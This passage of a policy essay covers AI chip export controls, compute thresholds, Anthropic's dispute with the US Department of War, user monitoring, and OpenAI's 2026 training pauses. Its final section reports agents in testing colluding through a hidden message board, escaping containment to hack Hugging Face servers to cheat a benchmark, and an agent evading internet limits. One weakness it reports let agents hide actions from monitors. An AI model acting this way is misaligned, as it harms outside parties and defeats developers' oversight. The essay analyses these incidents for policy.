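Huang argues that banning chip sales gives Huawei a protected home market, where it can grow, improve its products and eventually set global standards. Sales also bring in money for American research. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for the H200 rule, argued similarly in January that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's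 Dario Amodei opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

Huang is right that protection can help an industry grow, and China's government seems to agree, since it has been restricting H200 imports. But that undermines his case, because a government that turns away American chips to build its own industry is unlikely to let itself depend on them. Huawei is also limited by how many chips it can make. In a piece published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States. A company that can't make enough chips gains little at first from having more customers, though the extra revenue may help it expand later.

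Chinese dependence on US chips provides leverage only if the seller can threaten to cut off access. A chip keeps working for years after Nvidia sells it, but a data centre can cut off a customer who rents. Miller mentions in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that some analysts saw rentals as a possible source of leverage for this reason. By blocking rentals to Chinese companies, the United States has used up much of that leverage and given them another reason to buy from Huawei.

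The history of export controls gives some support to both sides of the debate. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on technology sales to communist countries. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, concludes that these limits delayed those countries' progress but did not prevent it. Such a delay is worthwhile if the country that imposes it can use the time well.

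### What a lead of months would secure

Senator Tim Scott opened the December hearing by saying there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". If he is right, a lead of even a few months at the end of the race could be decisive, but if the race has no end, the leader just gets each new ability somewhat earlier.

An army that receives a better model six months before its rival still has to test it, train people to use it and connect it to its other systems, which could easily take longer than six months. The advantage is clearer in cybersecurity, where a country can use the time to find and repair flaws, as the members of Project Glasswing did. A lead also gives developers time to test a model thoroughly, if they are willing to.

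In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri criticizes the common view that a country should drop its AI safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that this view depends on three false assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation, and that getting ahead without them makes a country safer.

Abiri argues against the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This shows that rivals quickly catch up with any particular model, but the leader keeps releasing new ones. A country can therefore stay six months ahead for years, even if rivals match each of its models within six months. Gaps in test scores also shrink when both countries' models approach full marks, whether or not the trailing country is catching up.

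His case against the second assumption is weaker. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, but much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. It is hard to know whether that finding applies to AI, where companies replace their best models every few months and a two-month delay matters more than it would to a car maker.

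The third part of his argument is the strongest. Without safety rules, a country's own companies may release models that help hackers and terrorists attack it, and may eventually build systems that nobody can control. If its rivals drop their rules too, everyone is in more danger, possibly without any change in who is ahead. This applies directly to terrorism, because an American lead over China does not protect against an attacker who uses an American model.

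The best reply to Abiri is that AI may speed up AI research and so widen a small lead. Suppose the leading country builds a system that doubles its rate of progress, and its rival builds an equivalent six months later. In those six months the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year, so the gap in ability doubles. But the rival then moves twice as fast too, and still reaches each milestone six months after the leader. The lead becomes decisive only if the speed-up keeps growing, the rival can't match it, or the leader uses the six months to do something the rival can't undo.

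Chips affect the second of these conditions, because automated researchers need chips to run on. A country that copied the system but had a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many researchers. This is a good argument for chip controls. It is a poor argument for dropping safety rules, because a serious mistake would be harder to correct in time if research sped up this much. Abiri's article is about deregulation, so someone can accept his conclusion and still want to deny China chips.

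Chip controls could reduce how much safety measures add to the risk from rivalry. In the worked example, a one-sided pause in training raised the expected loss from rivalry by 1.5 and did slight harm overall. If chip controls gave the United States enough of a lead to halve that increase, the pause would instead reduce total expected loss by 0.675, slightly more than the 0.65 reduction from access limits. Premise 3 is therefore less secure for a country that can also slow its rival. But the benefit depends on the country giving up some of its lead for safety, so a government gets no such benefit if it uses chip controls to win a race and then argues that any domestic rule would lose it.

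### Compute thresholds in law

Governments also use computing power to decide which of their own developers to regulate. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ and impose their main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

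A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore need

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

It would be above the European threshold but below the American ones.

These laws set thresholds for the number of training operations, but none of them forbids a developer from exceeding the threshold. In Europe, a developer that exceeds it must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn. The two American laws mostly concern safety procedures and incident reports.

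Gupta and Reddie think governments rely far too much on computing power to judge how dangerous AI is. They use the term "LLM Mirage" for the belief that danger rises with the computing power used in training. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) Ukraine's military, for example, uses AI models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Researchers have also found a Chinese-made dataset for training a system to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. No compute threshold would catch either, and a threshold can also burden a large model that has little to do with weapons.

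Gupta and Reddie add that a rule is easy to bargain away when it doesn't clearly state the harm it should prevent. When the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it complained about burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy, but didn't discuss which weapons the rule might have stopped. Gupta and Reddie see the H200 decision the same way. They want governments to define the weapons uses they fear and to test AI systems directly for the abilities those uses require, using up-to-date benchmarks.

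This criticism is stronger against chip controls than against the three laws. Denying China frontier chips won't stop its armed forces from building small targeting systems. The laws address different dangers, such as a general-purpose model that helps a novice make a pathogen or attack a power station. The largest models have usually been the first to gain such abilities, and a developer can estimate the number of operations training will take before there is a model to test. Computing power is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to test first.

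Training compute becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2026 could be matched in 2028 with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, far below the American threshold. Lowering the threshold every year would cover more and more small developers, many of them harmless. For terrorism, the models most likely to escape the threshold are small open-weight ones that an attacker can run privately, so regulators would need to test some of those regardless of size.

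## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War

Autocracy can arise at home as well as in the countries that chip controls target. In early 2026 the US Department of War took laws meant to keep saboteurs out of government computer systems and used them against Anthropic, an American company that had refused to allow two uses of its model.

### The two refused uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department didn't treat these terms as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

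That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

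On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

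Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### Who decides how the military uses AI

Elected officials, unlike Anthropic's executives, answer to voters for how the armed forces fight. Congress and the courts already decide what the military may lawfully do, so a supplier that forbids a lawful use substitutes its own judgement for theirs. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, saying military authority belongs to "the Commander-in-Chief and Department of War, not a tech company".

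The government also worried about how exceptions would work in practice. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the department to call the company in real time if it needed one. Few commanders would accept that during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor the military depends on creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

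The department denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. On this account, the department objected in principle to a supplier forbidding lawful uses.

That argument is serious and bears directly on the risk of autocracy. A company whose model ran much of the armed forces could shape policy without being elected. If its executives could switch the model off during a war they opposed, they would hold the kind of unaccountable power that people usually fear from governments.

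However, the argument justifies choosing another supplier but not punishing Anthropic. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. Anthropic's supposed veto was also weak, because the company couldn't see what the department asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

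"All lawful uses" also protects citizens only as well as the law does. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes a hypothetical system that combines data the government has bought, public camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications, all lawfully collected, to find possible crimes and recommend prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of real offences, and a malicious government could point it at political opponents and ignore its friends. Defendants rarely manage to prove that prosecutors singled them out, so each case might survive in court.

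### Two courts and two answers

The designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the first law. She left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation under the second law. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war.

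The final rulings also conflict:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Must the risk involve hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks failed |
| Was it lawful to act before giving Anthropic a hearing? | No | Yes, because of wartime urgency |
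| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Lin found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but the government later dropped its claim that the company could access a model already installed on military systems. A day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which the judge thought was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

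The appeals court required less to uphold the designation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and on the department's fear that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge read the second law as requiring malice, just as the first does.

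The majority's worry about unpredictable models is reasonable, but it applies to every frontier model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Every other frontier model is one too, and every developer trains its own models and can supply new versions. If those facts are enough, officials can exclude almost any AI company. Congress passed the first of these laws in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains left military networks open to attack, and the department's instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Sixteen years later, an administration applied the law to a domestic company after a dispute with it.

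The refusals also connect the dispute to terrorism. They seem to have happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The commercial safeguards were probably blocking sensitive biology. If so, a measure meant to keep pathogens from terrorists became evidence that Anthropic was a security risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials warn that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to a designation. That overstates the danger a little, because a developer can refuse to help terrorists without restricting the Pentagon. But a developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic may hesitate to add safeguards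 that occasionally get in officials' way.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December 2026, the court appeared not to have ruled on the request.

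For now, other federal agencies can use Claude, while the department can exclude it from its own contracts and tell contractors to stop using it in military work. Michael hasn't softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him on 20 November as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and asking who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". According to the court record, Anthropic's refusal was narrower than Michael describes.

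### Looking for ten plotters among 100 million users

Anthropic can't see what the department asks Claude, but providers can monitor most of their ordinary customers, and terrorism gives them good reasons to. To find the people behind suspicious requests, a provider has to check identities, look for patterns in messages and report some users to the police. This creates a record, under real names, of questions people thought were private.

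Suppose, using invented figures, that ten of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning attacks. An excellent detector might catch 90% of the plotters and wrongly flag only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag nine plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly one flag in 11,000 would be correct. To make true and false alarms equally common, the provider would need a false-alarm rate of about nine in 100 million.

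A biologist whose question is wrongly blocked loses some time, but a user who is wrongly reported may get a visit from the police. The main obstacle to checking the flags first is privacy rather than money. About nine people could read 100,000 conversations in a year, at ten minutes per conversation, but they would be strangers reading the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong, including novelists, worried parents and people who study terrorism.

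The same detector works far better against dissidents, because there are more of them. If a million of the 100 million users oppose the government, and the detector is equally accurate at recognising them, it finds 900,000 and wrongly flags about 99,000 others, so nine flags in ten are correct. An autocrat also worries less about mistakes, since frightening a few loyal citizens may even be useful. A system that is far too imprecise for its stated purpose can therefore be very effective for a political one, and an official could switch its purpose by changing what it looks for.

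There is still a case for reporting some users. OpenAI failed to alert the police before the Tumbler Ridge killings, and such failures can contribute to deaths. But we can't infer from one missed killer how many innocent people a lower reporting threshold would have exposed. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, which is few for a service with hundreds of millions of users and suggests that its staff screen out nearly everything before it reaches the police.

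Some precautions would keep most of the benefit. A second, independent check that flagged 90% of the real plotters and cleared 99% of the innocent would leave about eight plotters and 1,000 other people. Providers could report only specific threats of violence, never opinions, and police could be required to get a warrant to see anything beyond the reported messages. An outside company could verify a user's identity, tell the provider only that the check had succeeded, and reveal the name only if a court ordered it.

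Retention is harder, because providers need some history to notice patterns across accounts. They could delete cleared flags within weeks and keep other records for a few months. A law could also bar the government from using the data for anything except preventing violence, and require it to log every search for an independent auditor. These last rules matter most because they make deliberate abuse easier to catch, while the others limit good-faith mistakes.

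The worked example gives a rough estimate of how much abuse would be tolerable. Access limits prevented 0.85 of expected loss from terrorism and added 0.2 from autocracy. They would stop being worthwhile if they raised the risk of autocracy by more than 85%, from 1% a year to 1.85%. If an equivalent open-weight model appeared after four months and the monitoring stayed in place, that threshold would fall to 28%.

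### Leicht's argument about lockdown

Monitoring is one of many security measures that give officials more control over AI. In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht argues that nearly every such measure shifts power to the executive and the intelligence agencies, even when nobody intends it.

In Leicht's account, officials notice a real danger, such as a jailbreak or the theft of a model, and intervene too harshly. When industry objects, they withdraw only part of the intervention. Developers go along because they fear harsher measures or are frightened by their own models. Once information about the danger becomes classified, the intelligence agencies can claim that only they understand it, which is an argument for letting them make the next decision too. Leicht considers the National Security Agency's role under Executive Order 14409 an example, since an agency that sees every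 model first will find reasons to delay some.

He also thinks this control could last. Governments failed to contain strong encryption because anyone could copy the software, but frontier AI depends on expensive data centres and chips. A government could also use the most advanced systems to watch for anyone building competing ones.

The events of 2026 mostly fit Leicht's account. The export order on Fable 5 lasted only 19 days, but Anthropic's promises to the government continued after it ended. The White House accord in September is a partial exception, because it relies on companies to police themselves. Leicht's prediction is also hard to refute, since he can count both harsh and softened measures as steps towards lockdown. He would need to say what would count as a real reversal. A reasonable example would be a government publishing its tests and letting its emergency powers expire.

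*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, suggests why this concentration matters. It describes three ways AI could help a small group take over a country. Leaders could build systems loyal to them personally, someone could build a secret loyalty into a model that others trust, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Access limits are most relevant to the third, because access becomes more exclusive each time officials remove an approved user.

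Presidents depend on soldiers and civil servants, who have consciences, reputations and a fear of prison, and who sometimes refuse illegal orders. LawAI warns that AI systems that replaced them might always obey, and could act together at great speed and cover their tracks. Anthropic's two restrictions therefore serve a purpose beyond reliability. Even a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon would replace a soldier who might have refused to fire on a crowd, and automated surveillance would replace a clerk who might have talked to a journalist.

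Leicht accepts that giving everyone unrestricted access would also empower violent groups. He would tolerate considerably more misuse in exchange for wider access, but he thinks that dangerous people will eventually get highly capable models if nobody intervenes, and that no government will allow that. In the worked example, biological terrorism alone has a larger expected loss than autocracy, so a policy that ignored biological terrorism to protect liberty would be badly unbalanced.

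A government could also share a capability without giving it to everyone. It could exclude anonymous users but admit many institutions that don't answer to the president, such as state governments, universities, newspapers, courts and both parties' staff in Congress. Admitting them would help terrorists little, and a would-be autocrat would face opponents with equally good tools. The criteria for admission would have to be public, or officials could leave out the institutions that criticise them.

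### Surveillance in autocracies

Some governments already use AI in the ways critics fear the US government might. Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression* examined a police app used in Xinjiang, a region with a large Uyghur population. The system behind the app flagged people for behavior such as using too much electricity or avoiding their front door, and sent officers to investigate them. China's government called the wider campaign a fight against terrorism. The base-rate problem didn't stop the campaign, because the people harmed by the false alarms were the ones under suspicion.

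Such systems can also work as intended. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests.

Limits on access to frontier models would have made almost no difference in either case. Police in Xinjiang relied on checkpoints, databases and phone searches, and Chinese companies make their own facial-recognition models. Chip controls also have little effect on those models.

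Language models may change this, because they can read and summarise millions of messages that a state would otherwise need people to read. In 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help plan tools for monitoring social media and tracking the movements of Uyghurs. Providers of closed models can therefore refuse to help a state plan surveillance. But OpenAI had also found a Chinese monitoring tool that seemed to run partly on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. A government with its own developers and a choice of open models loses little more than convenience when an American company bans it.

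Limits on access may therefore increase autocracy at home more than they reduce it abroad. A country that monitors its chatbot users also makes it easier for autocrats to describe their own monitoring as normal.

### Remedies at home

Courts acted fastest in the Anthropic dispute. Judge Lin suspended most of the measures 17 days after the company sued, before they had done their full damage. But Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and could afford to fight in two courts. A user whom officials had secretly put on a list could not sue, because they would not know about it. Judges also defer to the executive on national security, especially in wartime. The conflicting rulings show how much the outcome can depend on which law officials choose.

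Congress could close that gap by requiring evidence of hostile intent under both supply-chain laws and, unless the danger is immediate, a hearing before the government excludes an American company. It could also settle the original argument by deciding whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Elected officials would then set the limits, as the government says they should, and no company would need to. Leicht wants Congress to pass even a minimal law soon, before a crisis prompts a hurried one, and favours the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would give independent evaluators a formal role.

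Outside evaluators could answer factual questions that the department and Anthropic argued over, such as whether a supplier could secretly alter a model. They would also weaken the intelligence agencies' claim to be the only experts. Leicht points to METR and Redwood Research's work on the Hugging Face attack as an example to follow. But evaluators can't decide who should control the military. They also need secure funding and a legal right of access, or the companies and agencies they examine can shut them out.

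LawAI makes the most ambitious proposal. Congress would list the government functions in which AI most threatens liberty and ban AI from them by default. The list might include criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. To use an AI system for one of these functions, the president would have to submit a detailed plan, with test results and rules on who could operate the system, and Congress would have to pass a law approving the plan. Testing and narrow tools would be exempt. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and suppliers who helped them, could face criminal penalties.

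Critics usually object that Congress is too slow and divided to judge complicated technology. LawAI suggests giving it a research office with separate staff for each party. Under a default ban, gridlock would also keep a system switched off, whereas now the executive can deploy whatever existing law allows when Congress does nothing. The ban would sometimes deny the police a useful tool against terrorists, and an urgent threat might need a temporary exception. The scheme would offer much less protection when the president's party controlled both chambers and did what he asked.

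Requiring consent also wouldn't have prevented the designation of Anthropic, because the designation punished a supplier and didn't deploy anything. Narrower supply-chain laws would address that more directly, and they would be easier to pass than a new approval system. Consent is better suited to the surveillance system in LawAI's example, where every source of data is lawful and no single citizen can see enough of it to bring a case.

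## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

Rules on how officials and customers may use AI don't cover a model that its developer is still testing in-house. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing in-house broke into another company's computers.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and using other tools. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack by asking each one to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden answer. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was responsible for most of the attack.

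The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service, and then a way onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 7 and 13 July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

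Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they seem to have been trying to cheat on the test. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. Most already had the right answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

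Some agents noted that the attack was unethical and refused to join. One stopped because it had no permission to touch a real company's systems, then resumed when another agent posted "GO".

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on the company's premises and say that, apart from the redactions noted in their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited their investigation to the week of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the period when, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message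 board and reaching the internet. OpenAI did not link its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

### A model acts while it is in training

Identity checks, nationality rules and trusted access would have made no difference because the research model had no customers. OpenAI could have restricted its own use of the model, and by its own account that might have been enough. In a later test, adding the software and instructions that surround the public ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. A system that monitors agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already had both safeguards but wasn't using either in the earlier tests.

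The trouble started in training rather than in the July tests, which makes it a weaker argument for use restrictions that apply inside the company. In reinforcement learning, a developer sets a model tasks, scores what it does, and adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model therefore has to act before it is finished, often with access to real computers. OpenAI's agents first left each other notes and got online during training runs in May and June. Over one of these runs, they probed the systems around their tasks more and more often, and the training rewarded some of this.

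Loss of control is therefore the hardest case for a policy that restricts use but not training, because a half-trained model on OpenAI's servers can already do damage on its own, even though a terrorist can't use it.

A developer can still make training safer without stopping it. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That is a large burden, but much smaller than that of not training at all. The case for sometimes stopping anyway is that the safeguards may not be ready, and researchers quoted by Axios doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents.

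### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's halts had different effects, though news reports often call them all "pauses". A halt to training stops a model from becoming more capable. A halt to internal use stops the company from running a model it already has, and a halt to release keeps that model from the public.

| What OpenAI stopped | Kind of halt | When |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model built for long tasks | Internal use | Disclosed 20 July |
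| Running frontier models in research clusters with code or internet tools | Internal use, and training that relied on it | After the July intrusion; restored in stages |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training | Two weeks; announced 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Training | Until 28 August |
| Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Training and internal use | 20 September to 1 October |
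| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Postponed in the autumn |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first entry, which was unrelated to Hugging Face. A model designed to work for long periods had failed in ways the company's tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests.

OpenAI announced the two-week pause in August, so people usually date it to that month, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places it in July. The pause was narrower than headlines suggested. OpenAI acknowledged that it "did not halt all research", and smaller training runs continued under tighter rules while the largest one waited. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, with some small experimental runs still on hold. GPT-6 Astra came out in September,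 with its full hacking abilities available only to testers.

The September pause was broader. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes it to an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was trying to identify someone from clues in a blog post when it got around the restrictions on its internet access and questioned another company's chatbot.

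The questions were harmless, but the failure was serious because OpenAI had judged the training safe on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The agent did this even though the scoring already penalised it. An alert reached a human reviewer, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff shut it down about two and a half hours later. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that staff who received its most severe alerts should stop the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this was one of those alerts, staff took about five times as long as the policy allowed.

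OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused training of its other leading models. It announced the wider pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, and some early reports linked the two.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it ended this pause on 1 October, resuming both training and internal use. It will not further train the model involved in the September incident. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. But it did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had no way to know that the pause was over.

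METR and Redwood Research had reported a day earlier that a pilot review had found several other weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its public safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

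Separately, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. Good behaviour in one model evidently doesn't guarantee it in the next, since the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, never tried to break into the surrounding systems when OpenAI gave it a test based on the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its public safeguards, tried in 56% of runs.

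Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a better model. It also reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping some future models inside their laboratories permanently. This would keep those models from terrorists unless someone stole them, but it would do little about loss of control, since the July attack came from a model that had never left the laboratory.

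### Three proposals to slow training

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories worry that AI systems will soon do nearly all AI research, and that progress will then become too fast for people to oversee.

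The letter is not binding and doesn't define how fast is too fast. The Institute for Progress (IFP) examined its claims and found good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but weaker evidence about how much this will speed up progress. IFP suggests making the pace depend on limits set in advance. Experts would decide which kinds of automated research are too risky and at what level, and a company that exceeded a limit would have incentives to move staff and chips into safety work or useful applications. Checking whether companies had exceeded the limits would take technology that hardly exists yet, so IFP wants the government and industry to build a data centre whose activities outsiders can fully verify.

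Anthropic's Dario Amodei has the same trigger in mind. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The other two steps depended on companies and governments that had made no commitments.

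Amodei went further on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he now wants federal law to require a risk assessment before each training run and before a company uses a new model internally. The evaluators would have the same access as employees, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest, although smaller research projects continued.

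Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, a limit on internal use that is meant to slow training. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter wait to competition and investors' impatience. This competitive pressure is a good argument for a law that binds all AI companies.

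The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a much stricter scheme. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries would join or come under pressure to join. The limits would apply from the start, without an incident to trigger them, and last until researchers had solved the main safety problems, which could take decades.

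The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit would be a tenth of the computing power at which the EU's extra duties begin. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about four times the limit to train its R1 model, released in January 2025.

To check compliance, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and give inspectors physical access to large data centres. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone secretly running a cluster of that size could therefore complete a training run that required approval, but would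 struggle to complete a banned one.

### Rivals, inspectors and the president

The usual objection to a pause is that rivals will carry on, as they did in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's statement that it didn't need one if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. Scher and colleagues accept that the objection also applies to countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

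OpenAI's experience suggests that a short pause uses up only a small part of a six-month lead. Its two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, add up to 25 days, or about a seventh of such a lead, even if OpenAI stopped everything both times. It still released a new flagship model in September. Any ground it lost to Anthropic would not have put the United States further behind China, because both companies are American. Premise 3 is that limits on training slow the country that imposes them and may hand over a lead. OpenAI admits that the summer's measures brought great cost and delay, which supports the first part, but there is no sign that they handed over a lead. This is weak evidence about a pause of six months or more, which nobody has tried.

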